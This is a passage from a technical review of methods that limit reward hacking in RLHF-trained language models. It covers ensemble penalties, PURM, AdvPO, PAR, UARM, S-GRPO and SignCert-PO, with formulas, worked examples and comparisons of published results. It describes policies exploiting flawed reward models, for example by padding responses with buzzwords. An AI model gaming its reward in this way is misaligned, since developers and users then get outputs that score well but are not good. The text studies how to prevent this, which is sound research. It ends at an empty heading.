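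The adversary's β describes how wrong the reward model might be, while the β in the KL penalty describes how far the policy may move, so the two don't have to be equal. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity, which removes λ as a free choice but makes the result depend heavily on well-calibrated variances.

### When uncertainty raises the reward

The same paper derives a second formula with the signs reversed:

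optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

For a normal distribution this equals m + v/(2β), so uncertainty now raises the reward. In the ten-member example at β = 1, the reward is 1.78. If a second output is equally likely under the reference policy and all ten models score it 0, the optimal policy is 5.9 times as likely to produce the disputed output as the second one under the optimistic reward, and 3.3 times as likely under the mean. Under the pessimistic reward, the second output is 1.6 times as likely as the disputed one.

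The optimistic formula comes from shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, then treating exp(r/β) as the probability that an output with reward r is a success. Averaging this probability over the possible rewards and applying Bayes' rule to the reference policy gives the formula. The exponential gives high rewards the most weight in the average.

The optimistic formula averages over the reward errors as if they were independent of the policy, while the pessimistic formula assumes they are adversarial to it. A developer who only wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty needs neither formula, because that objective is linear in the reward and so depends only on the mean reward.

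Pessimism fits a fixed reward model better, because optimization favors outputs that the model overrates. Optimism makes more sense when trying an uncertain output produces data that can correct the reward. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes such a task, in which an agent in a simulated four-room building learns distinguishable skills. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the agent's current skill from its path, and the agent gets a higher reward when the discriminator can identify the skill. Both networks train at the same time. Places unfamiliar to the discriminator yield little reward, so the agent may stop going there, and the discriminator then never learns about them. An earlier method called DISDAIN trains an ensemble of discriminators and adds a bonus for their disagreement, and agents trained this way learn more skills.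 The bonus shrinks as the discriminators learn. With frozen reward models, more visits wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, so the bonus would keep rewarding the policy for outputs that the models can't score reliably.

### Ensembles against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues tested the three ensemble rules with the gold-model design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most proxies had 44 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The researchers trained five proxies on the same data, which covered 46,000 prompts, using different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels.

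With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three rules beat the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or variance rule, but it declined under the mean rule when labels were flipped.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in PPO training. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without a noticeable loss in gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensemble therefore helped in a way that the KL penalty alone couldn't, by penalizing doubtful outputs more than others.

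Disagreement among the proxies shows a similar pattern. With clean labels, their variance almost tripled while the policy trained on the mean. With flipped labels, the variance started higher and grew about 2.5-fold under the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1. This shows that the penalty worked as intended, but a policy trained to avoid disagreement will naturally show less of it, so the gold scores are better evidence.

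A λ of 0.1 is also far below 50, the default from Hahami and colleagues' later theory when the KL coefficient is 0.01. A mild penalty was enough here, and Coste and colleagues found that performance changed little over a reasonable range of λ. These results therefore support penalizing variance in general, but not the specific coefficient.

Four or five proxies did noticeably better than three, and the gains remained with larger proxies of 1.3 billion parameters. But the models are small by today's standards, and the only label errors were random flips, not the shared biases that an ensemble can't detect. Hahami and colleagues also cite a study in which the minimum sometimes did worse than the mean because the ensemble was small or its members made similar errors.

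### PURM's overlap penalty

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) replaces the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output. Its authors argue that a large s isn't a problem in itself if the means are far apart, so they measure how much an output's reward distribution overlaps with those of other outputs. For two normal distributions, the overlap is

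√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

This is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. If both standard deviations are 1, the coefficient is 0.61 when the means are two points apart and 0.14 when they are four points apart. During training, PURM stores the distributions of up to a million recent outputs. The uncertainty u of a new output is the average overlap between its distribution and the stored ones, and its reward becomes μ − λu, with λ = 10.

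In a test, PURM's average uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached 50% and fell beyond it. This is the right pattern, because at 50% the labels contain no information. Disagreement within an ensemble of five didn't follow this pattern.

For policy training, the reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and PPO trained Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from the HH dialogues. An AI judge compared the results with GPT-4o's responses:

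| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble mean | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble variance rule | 47.8% | 896 |
| Ensemble minimum | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensemble rules delayed the peak, but only the minimum raised it above the single model's, by about a point. This is a much weaker result for ensembles than Coste and colleagues found with a gold reward model. PURM's lead is larger, although picking each method's best checkpoint favors methods whose win rates fluctuate. PURM's results also depended on how heavily it penalized uncertainty. With λ = 0, it did about as well as the single model, and with λ = 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

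The overlap penalty did better than subtracting λs directly, but it can exaggerate the lead of a high-scoring output and rank a low-scoring output above an average one. Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and the stored means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An output with a mean of 0 has an average overlap of 0.71, so PURM lowers its reward to −7.1. An output with a mean of 4 has an overlap of only 0.26, so its reward becomes 1.4, which increases its lead over the first output from 4 points to 8.5. An output with a mean of −4 also has an overlap of 0.26, so its reward becomes −6.6, which is higher than the reward for the output with a mean of 0.

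PURM therefore penalizes typical scores more than extreme ones, even though an inflated score is likely to be extreme. A larger s partly offsets this. If the output with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 3, its penalty rises from 2.6 to 5.1. PURM thus depends on the reward model predicting a wide distribution for inflated scores. An inflated score at the top of the range gets the smallest penalty when the reward model is confident in it.

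### AdvPO: one adversary for all outputs

The ensemble rules and PURM penalize every output separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that this is more cautious than necessary. Their method, AdvPO, uses a last-layer estimate much like the Bayesian one described earlier. For an output with embedding e, the uncertainty is

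b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The matrix M replaces H in the earlier formula and sums over single outputs instead of differences within pairs, while b sets the level of confidence. AdvPO doesn't subtract this from each reward. Instead it looks for the one set of final-layer weights, within the region that the data allow, that makes the policy as a whole look worst compared with a set of reference responses. These can be human-written answers or outputs of the starting model. Let g be the policy's average embedding minus the references' average embedding. The worst allowed weights lower the policy's average lead by

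b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

A small example shows why this is less pessimistic. Let M be the identity matrix and b = 1, and suppose the policy produces two outputs equally often, with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). Penalizing them separately gives each a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. But if the reward model's second weight is too high, it overrates the first output and underrates the second, so that error can't inflate both rewards. The outputs' average embedding is (1, 0), so the penalty without references is 1. If the references also average (1, 0), g is zero and there is no penalty.

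In practice, AdvPO lowers an output's reward according to how far its embedding points in the direction the policy has moved away from the references. If the embedding points back toward them, the reward can increase. However, averaging can hide errors in the rewards of individual outputs. The output (1, 1) may still be badly overrated, and AdvPO responds only once the policy produces it often enough to change g.

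Zhang and colleagues first checked the estimate against a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters. As they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, the estimated uncertainty rose with the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The uncertainty estimated from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less closely, particularly on the TL;DR summaries.

They then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and people compare the outputs. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses, and the rest are ties:

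| Opponent | HH: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with the same references | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Separate penalty for each output, same estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On TL;DR, most of AdvPO's advantage over PPO seems to come from the references. The lead shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them, and AdvPO loses its advantage without them. The references make much less difference on HH, where their quality varies. The fairest test of the adversary is therefore to compare AdvPO with PPO using the same references, where AdvPO leads by 10.5 points on HH and 16 on TL;DR. Judging from the percentages, there were about 200 comparisons for HH and 100 for TL;DR, so chance could explain some of these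 leads.

The separate penalty with the same uncertainty estimate beat plain PPO on both datasets, by 33.5% to 27% on HH and by 50% to 30% on TL;DR. An estimate that takes little compute was therefore useful even without the adversary.

### Transformations that use only the reward's size

A developer can also reshape the reward without estimating its uncertainty. Clipping sets every reward beyond a limit to that limit, and a sigmoid compresses high and low rewards gradually. Both depend only on the size of the reward, so two outputs with the same score get the same transformed reward, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of examples like one and none like the other.

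The shape of such a function determines how errors in the underlying estimate affect the policy. Li and colleagues studied this in tasks like the four-room building, where the reward depends on q, the probability the discriminator gives the correct answer. A common choice is log q minus a constant. Suppose q should be 0.05, but the discriminator is equally likely to be 0.03 too high or 0.03 too low. The logarithmic reward is then either 0.47 too high or 0.92 too low, so on average it is 0.22 too low even though the errors in q cancel. A linear reward is off by only 0.03 either way and has no bias. The logarithm does the most harm when q is small, which is typical early in training and in tasks with many possible answers.

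Li and colleagues therefore use max(q − p, 0), where p is the probability of the correct answer before the agent has observed anything. They set negative values to zero because observations should normally make the correct answer more likely. Agents learned faster with this clipped linear reward than with the logarithmic one in digit recognition, skill discovery and a robot's object counting. In the skill discovery task, which had 128 possible skills, the clipped reward nearly matched DISDAIN without using an ensemble.

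To find out why, they replaced the discriminator in the digit task with a fully trained one. All the rewards then worked about equally well, so the linear reward's advantage seems to come from handling errors better. But the analysis assumes that errors in q are symmetric around zero, and a policy that exploits a reward model breaks this symmetry by favoring outputs that the model overrates. Li and colleagues didn't test language models.

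### PAR: a sigmoid around a reference

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, developed a bounded reward for language models, called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the starting model writes one or more reference responses. The policy's reward is

σ(r − r_ref)

averaged over the references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the output beats a reference response. Moving from level with the reference to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward. Moving from four points ahead to five adds only 0.01, so the policy has little to gain from pushing an already high score further.

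Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared PAR with other methods. An AI judge compared each policy after one epoch with the starting model, which would score 50% against itself:

| Method | Change to the reward | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | None | 0.1% |
| Clip | Limits it to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − reference value) | 47.6% |
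| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Minmax | Rescales it by the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. Clipping also bounds the reward, but it failed completely, probably because its limits follow the running mean. As the policy's scores rise, so do the limits, and higher scores continue to increase the reward. PAR instead compares every output with responses from a fixed model.

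The choice of reference also matters in the log-sigmoid method. The function levels off above the reference value but falls almost linearly below it, so bad and terrible outputs still get clearly different rewards, whereas PAR gives them nearly the same reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neither the log-sigmoid alone nor subtracting a reference alone improved alignment. If the reference value is too low, the reward levels off while the policy still has much to learn, and if it is too high, the function stays nearly linear and barely changes the rewards. Fu and colleagues found that PAR also did much worse without a reference, though one per prompt was enough.

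Plain PPO's win rate of 0.1% shows how unstable this training setup was, with a KL coefficient of only 0.005. In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, as did a simple ceiling on the reward. Stopping plain PPO early would have avoided the collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint and mainly makes the choice of stopping point matter less. When they trained for a second epoch, PAR's win rate held up while those of WARM and Minmax fell.

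PAR also helps by avoiding very large rewards, which make prediction harder for PPO's second network, the critic, whether or not the rewards are reliable. Fu and colleagues prove that PAR limits the variance of the critic's prediction target to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, the limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. Their training curves are more convincing, because they show a much steadier critic loss under PAR.

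PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On HH with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the plain reward fell from about 68% to 52%, while PAR ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the plain reward finished slightly ahead, at about 84% against PAR's 81%. Besides the missing critic, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may contribute, because it enlarges the small differences that the sigmoid leaves between high-scoring outputs.

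### When a bounded reward is enough

A bounded reward can serve as an uncertainty penalty when high scores are themselves a sign of unreliability. Fu and colleagues found evidence that high scores are less reliable. The reward model's predicted probability that a response would beat the reference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference's. Beyond that, higher scores were a weaker indication of quality. PAR weakens the incentive to raise the score further in this region, but only gradually, and its slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum.

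PAR's limit on the reward also works when every reward model makes the same mistake. If a policy finds a phrase that adds eight points to each of the ten scores in an ensemble, the variance doesn't change, so the pessimistic formula raises the reward by the full eight points. With PAR, no trick can add more than one point to the transformed reward.

Bounding the reward doesn't help with errors of ordinary size. If a reward model gives an extra point for length, a policy near the reference still gains 0.23 from it, close to the most PAR gives for any one-point increase. A sigmoid also gives the same reward to two outputs that both score two points above the reference, even if the ensemble members agree on one and disagree on the other. And if a very high score is correct, bounding it discards useful information.

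A developer with an ensemble can combine both approaches by applying the sigmoid to each member's score before averaging. Suppose every model gives the reference a score of 0. An output that all ten models score at 1.2 gets a reward of 0.77. The earlier output with eight scores of 2 and two of −2 has the same mean but gets 0.73, so disagreement lowers its reward slightly, even without λ. Below the reference, disagreement raises the reward slightly instead. An output with two scores of 2 and eight of −2 gets 0.27, compared with 0.23 for one that all ten models score at −1.2.

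## Weighting the policy update by reliability

A developer can scale the advantages calculated from uncertain rewards instead of lowering the rewards themselves. The two approaches can have opposite effects on the same output, with one making it more likely and the other making it less likely.

### Penalties and weights within a group

Suppose output i has reward rᵢ and uncertainty uᵢ, and a developer subtracts λuᵢ from the reward, in the spirit of the pessimistic rewards that Hahami and colleagues derive. The group mean then falls by λ times the average uncertainty ū, so the Dr.GRPO advantage becomes

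Aᵢ − λ(uᵢ − ū)

Equal penalties cancel out, as noted earlier. When uncertainty varies, the penalty lowers the advantage of outputs with above-average uncertainty and raises the advantage of the rest.

A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the advantage instead. It shrinks the update for an uncertain output, whether that update would raise or lower the output's probability.

The difference matters most for an output that is uncertain but good, such as a correct answer in an unusual style. Suppose its uncertainty is 5 and the other three outputs in its group each have an uncertainty of 1, so ū is 2. The reward model might score the answer 9 and the others 6, 5 and 4, or it might underrate the answer at 2 and score the others 9, 7 and 6. The mean score is 6 in both cases.

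| Treatment | Advantage if scored 9 | Advantage if scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | −4 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0 | −7 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | −3 | −10 |
| Weight of 0.25 | +0.75 | −1 |

The weight is better for this answer in both columns. With λ = 2, the penalty trains the policy away from a good answer that the reward model scored correctly. But if the output were bad and the reward model had overrated it at 9, the penalty would be better, because the weight would still leave a push of +0.75, which can add up over thousands of updates.

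*Sail into the Headwind*, which studies training on a fixed preference dataset, similarly distinguishes poor choices that look good from decent choices that look bad. A penalty counters the first error but worsens the second, while a weight reduces the effect of both without correcting either. A penalty therefore makes more sense when most uncertain outputs with high scores are exploits.

### UARM's weighted advantage

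UARM turns the width of each output's prediction interval into a reliability weight. Pan and colleagues divide the width by z, which is 1.645 for a 90% interval, and treat the result as the standard deviation nᵢ of the noise in that reward. The variance of the group's rewards, σ², should then be roughly the variance of the true rewards plus the average noise variance. Subtracting the noise gives an estimate of the true variance:

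s² = max(0, σ² − average of nᵢ²) + ζ

Here ζ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With μ as the group mean, the advantage is

s² / (s² + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − μ) / s

The first factor, the reliability weight, minimizes the average squared error in estimating how much an output's true reward differs from the mean. If the true difference is d and the observed difference is d plus noise, multiplying the observed difference by w estimates d with an average squared error of (1 − w)²s² + w²nᵢ², which is smallest at w = s² / (s² + nᵢ²).

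The earlier example illustrates the formula. Its four responses have rewards of 20, 8, 5 and 3, with a mean of 9 and a variance of 43.5. If the noise standard deviations are 10 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the average noise variance is 25.75, which leaves s² = 17.75 and s = 4.21. The padded response then gets a weight of 0.15 and the others get 0.95. The noise values are assumed and the advantages below are calculated by hand, so neither comes from the paper.

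| Response | Reward | GRPO | UARM | UARM with a precision-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with buzzwords | 20 | +1.67 | +0.39 | +0.52 |
| Concise and useful | 8 | −0.15 | −0.22 | +0.59 |
| Third response | 5 | −0.61 | −0.90 | −0.09 |
| Fourth response | 3 | −0.91 | −1.35 | −0.54 |

UARM removes most of the padded response's advantage but makes the useful response's advantage slightly more negative. The formula still uses the ordinary group mean, which the doubtful score of 20 raises above 8. Dividing by 4.21 instead of GRPO's 6.60 then moves the useful response's negative advantage further below zero.

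A precision-weighted mean, which weights each reward by 1/nᵢ², would be about 5.4. With this mean and the rest of the formula unchanged, the useful response gets the highest advantage in the group. However, the result then depends more heavily on the noise estimates. If the reward model gave the padded response a wrongly low noise estimate of 0.5, the weighted mean would rise to 13.7, and the useful response would do worse than it does with the ordinary mean.

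The useful response's probability can also rise despite its negative advantage. UARM's four advantages sum to −2.08 instead of zero, and because probabilities must sum to one, any probability that some responses lose goes to others. If these four responses were equally likely and the only ones possible, those with advantages above the average of −0.52 would gain probability, including the useful response at −0.22. In a real language model, a single update on this group would mostly shift probability to responses outside it, and the comparison with the average would hold only over many similar groups.

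UARM does better when all the rewards are equally doubtful, because it shrinks the advantages, which is appropriate when a group's scores are closely spaced and unreliable. If every output has the same noise variance, the formula simplifies to the GRPO advantage times s/σ. Pan and colleagues describe this case as standard GRPO, but the advantages are smaller. If noise accounts for half of the observed variance, for example, they are 71% of their GRPO size.

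### How UARM overstates the noise

The conversion from interval width to noise seems to be off by a factor of two. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the center, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. Dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the correct standard deviation and four times the correct variance. Earlier in the paper, Pan and colleagues define uncertainty as half the interval's width, but here they use the full width without explaining the change, so this may be a slip.

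The factor of two changes the result in the example. If the true noise standard deviations are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the published formula uses 20, 2, 2 and 2. Its average noise variance is 103, well above the observed variance of 43.5, so the estimate s² falls to ζ. All four advantages become almost zero, and the policy learns very little from the group. Using half the width gives the advantages in the table.

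Even with the correct width, one very uncertain output can have the same effect on a whole group. Raising the padded response's noise from 10 to 13 changes the fourth response's advantage from −1.35 to −2.83, because s becomes small. At 14, the average noise variance exceeds the observed variance and all the advantages fall almost to zero. Developers could avoid this abrupt change by setting a substantial minimum for s².

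The formula also treats the full width of each interval as error in the predicted median, but the intervals are built to contain individual scores, so their width includes disagreement among annotators. Suppose the reward model correctly predicts medians of 6, 5, 4 and 3 for four outputs, and individual scores scatter around each median with a standard deviation of 2. The predicted medians have a variance of 1.25 and the estimated noise variance is 4, so s² again falls to ζ and the policy would learn almost nothing, even though the predicted medians are correct.

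Training a policy with these advantages would show how much such problems matter in practice, but the experiments described earlier test only reward prediction and include no trained policy. They therefore support the uncertainty estimates, but not the advantage formula or the abstract's claim that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment compared with standard GRPO.

### S-GRPO: one weight for the whole group

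Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a similar weight in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*. Their method, S-GRPO, applies to math problems with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward can also be misleading, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer and mostly sound reasoning sometimes reaches a wrong one.

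S-GRPO assumes that each reward has the same probability p of being flipped. If a share k of the group receives a reward of 1, the estimated share that deserves it is

t = (k − p) / (1 − 2p)

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. Shen and colleagues then look for the weight w that brings the observed advantage a closest to the true advantage a\*. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the average squared error is w² − 2w · Cov(a, a\*) + 1. The best weight is therefore the covariance itself:

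w = (1 − 2p) · √(t(1 − t) / (k(1 − k)))

For a group of eight answers, this gives:

| Right answers recorded | Weight, p = 10% | Weight, p = 15% | Weight, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At p = 15%, eight wrong answers would produce 1.2 false successes on average, so a single recorded success is weak evidence that the policy solved the problem. But by ignoring such successes, S-GRPO also discards a lone right answer to a hard problem, even when the reasoning is sound. It also gives all eight answers the same weight, so it can't single out a doubtful answer within a group.

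Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 math problems and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.5% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

The Dr.GRPO results for the two larger models come from earlier papers, so those comparisons are less controlled than the ones with GRPO. For their own runs, Shen and colleagues report the average of each run's three best checkpoints.

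When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random, GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 training steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. The weight can therefore help a policy learn, but this test used the random noise that the formula assumes. Real mistakes are less regular, and a single p can't describe both ends of the range that Shen and colleagues cite for reasoning errors among correct answers, which runs from 3.5% to 51.8% depending on the model and benchmark.

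### SignCert-PO's radius

Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), by Ono and colleagues, gives each output its own weight without using an ensemble or the reward model's training data. It calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse the sign of the output's advantage.

The final layer computes the reward as w · h + b, where h is the output's embedding, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the weights change by δ, the constant b cancels when the group mean is subtracted, and the advantage of output j becomes

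Aⱼ + δ · (hⱼ − h̄)

where h̄ is the average embedding in the group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term can't be larger than ‖δ‖ · ‖hⱼ − h̄‖, and it reaches this size when δ points along hⱼ − h̄ or directly against it. The shortest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. An output has a small radius if its reward is close to the group mean or its embedding is far from the group's average.

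They then assume that the weights could be wrong by up to ε in any direction and replace each advantage with its worst case. A positive advantage falls by ε · ‖hⱼ − h̄‖, and a negative one rises by the same amount. Both changes are equivalent to multiplying the advantage by

1 − ε / Δⱼ

With ε = 0.4, three outputs might come out as follows:

| Advantage | Distance from average embedding | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
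|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | +1 |
| +3 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.33 | −1 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.1 | −3 | +3 |

SignCert-PO treats every direction as equally uncertain, so its radius, unlike the Bayesian last layer described earlier, doesn't reflect how much training data supports a score. Ono and colleagues show that measuring distances with that layer's matrix H would give a Bayesian version of the radius, but computing H requires the training data.

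The radius also can't be used to tell a mild exploit from an extreme one. The advantage equals w · (hⱼ − h̄), so doubling an output's deviation from the average embedding doubles both the advantage and the distance, which leaves the radius unchanged. The radius depends only on the angle between the deviation and the reward model's weights.

Still, the radius seems informative. In a test on summaries, outputs with larger radii more often had the same advantage sign under the proxy and gold reward models. The radius also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole reward model, although the radius is derived only for changes to the final layer.

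### When the weight turns negative

An output whose radius is smaller than ε gets a negative weight, so training pushes its probability in the opposite direction from what its reward suggests. Ono and colleagues don't clip the weights at zero, and they choose ε in each batch so that a fixed share q of the outputs have a radius below it. In their best setting for the smallest policy, q was 0.4, so training reversed the updates for 40% of the outputs.

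They justify this by noting that, for each of these outputs, some final layer within the allowed range gives the advantage the opposite sign. But this doesn't make the opposite sign likely. In their Bayesian version, averaging over the plausible final layers gives back the original advantage, and the probability of a different sign is never above one half. The last row of the table above shows the risk, since a slightly bad output with an unusual embedding is strongly reinforced.

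Because ε depends on the batch, the method would reverse the same share of updates even if the reward model were perfect. In practice, the smallest weights mostly go to outputs with small advantages, so many reversals involve outputs that the reward model scores as about average. A comparison with weights clipped at zero would show whether the reversals help, but Ono and colleagues don't report one.

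A simpler version of SignCert-PO ignores how unusual an output's embedding is and bases the weight only on the size of the advantage, which is equivalent to subtracting the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch. With Pythia 1B on summaries, Dr.GRPO reached a win rate of 21.0%, the simpler version 54.3% and SignCert-PO 60.0%. The simpler version therefore achieved about 85% of SignCert-PO's improvement over Dr.GRPO.

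Ono and colleagues also argue against using one worst-case reward model for all outputs, as AdvPO does, because that model corrects every output along the same direction. They say that reliable and unreliable outputs therefore receive the same penalty. This is slightly overstated, since AdvPO's penalty varies with an output's embedding, though not with how easily the output's advantage could change sign.

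### SignCert-PO against other methods

Ono and colleagues used the gold-model design to test SignCert-PO on TL;DR summaries and AlpacaFarm instructions. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 policies against reward models of the same size, and a stronger model compared each policy's outputs with reference answers. The ensemble baseline uses three reward models and penalizes their disagreement. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), a 2025 method by Juntao Dai and colleagues, is meant to keep the policy to outputs that an earlier policy would produce.

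| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
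| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six settings, but its lead is large only with Pythia 1B on TL;DR and Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. In the other three, it beats AdvPO by one to three points, which could be due to variation between training runs. In the sixth, TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, BSPO beats it by 12 points and Dr.GRPO does about equally well.

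With Pythia 1B, the policy trained with the ensemble ended up worse than before training, and a published sample repeats the word "help" over and over. This is strange, given that Coste and colleagues had found that the same kind of penalty reduced overoptimization. Using larger reward models in the ensemble didn't improve the result, and the paper reporting it doesn't explain the failure.

The 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B also depends on when training stops. At its best point, Dr.GRPO reached 55.8%, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Most of the final gap therefore comes from Dr.GRPO's later decline, which a developer could avoid by stopping early if they could reliably detect its start. SignCert-PO still needed a large enough KL penalty, because its gold reward also collapsed when the penalty was very small.

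The methods ranked in the same order under a different judge. When Gemma 3 27B, a model unrelated to the policies and reward models, judged the Pythia 1B summaries, SignCert-PO won 43.7% of its comparisons, AdvPO 25.1% and Dr.GRPO 13.3%. Quality was still limited, though. The paper's sample summary from SignCert-PO is mostly a string of fragments.

The method's training steps are about as fast as Dr.GRPO's, but it's hard to tune. With Pythia 1B, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the win rate from 20% to 60%. With Qwen 1.5B, the best value was 0.1, and raising q to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 66% to 54%, even though the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the win rate as judged by the gold model, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

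More labels for the reward model didn't have a simple effect either. With Pythia 1B on TL;DR, the results were:

| Preference pairs | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO, best q | Values of q that beat Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 116,000 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 5 of 6 |
| About 580,000 | 63.3% | 68.0% | 3 of 6 |
| About 1.2 million | 55.3% | 77.9% | 6 of 6 |
| About 2.3 million | 64.1% | 56.1% | None |

The decline in the last row doesn't fit Ono and colleagues' conclusion that the method doesn't hurt when the reward model is already reliable. They attribute the decline to overfitting in the reward model, but Dr.GRPO used the same amount of data and had its best result in that row. Each row after the first comes from a single run, so the decline could also be chance.

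Keeping the reward model accurate can help about as much as weighting the updates. Ono and colleagues also tried off-policy corrected reward modeling, which periodically retrains the reward model as the policy changes. With Pythia 1B, this retraining raised Dr.GRPO's win rate to 57.6%, and adding SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3%.

### Sending uncertain outputs to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) score most outputs with a fast reward model and use a slower language model with stronger reasoning when the reward model is uncertain.

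Sending uncertain outputs to a judge can correct the group mean, which a weight on the advantages leaves unchanged. For example, a low score from the judge for the padded response would make the useful response's advantage positive. This approach also avoids the main weakness of a penalty, because an uncertain output that turns out to be good can keep its high score. But each call to the judge takes extra compute, and the reward model's uncertainty estimates have to identify the outputs it scores unreliably. If the reward model gives the padded response a score of 20 with high confidence, that response isn't sent to the judge.

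## What noise and its correction do to stability and convergence

Wrong rewards can hurt the stability, speed, or final quality of training, and fixing one of these problems can cause another. Training is stable if its updates don't swing widely or make the policy collapse. Speed is how much the policy improves per update, and final quality is how good its outputs truly are once further training no longer helps.

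In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) ran a small test that shows a trade-off between stability and speed. They trained Llama-3.2-1B for 50 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with random errors in the rewards. On average, 10% of wrong answers received the reward for a right one, and 20% of right answers received nothing. They also varied the clip, which limits how far training can move an output's probability before new samples are drawn. Accuracy reached 57.0% with a standard clip, 51.3% with no clip and 50.3% with a tight one. Some clipping seems to help with noisy updates, but the tight clip probably slowed learning too much for a 50-step run.

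### The signal factor

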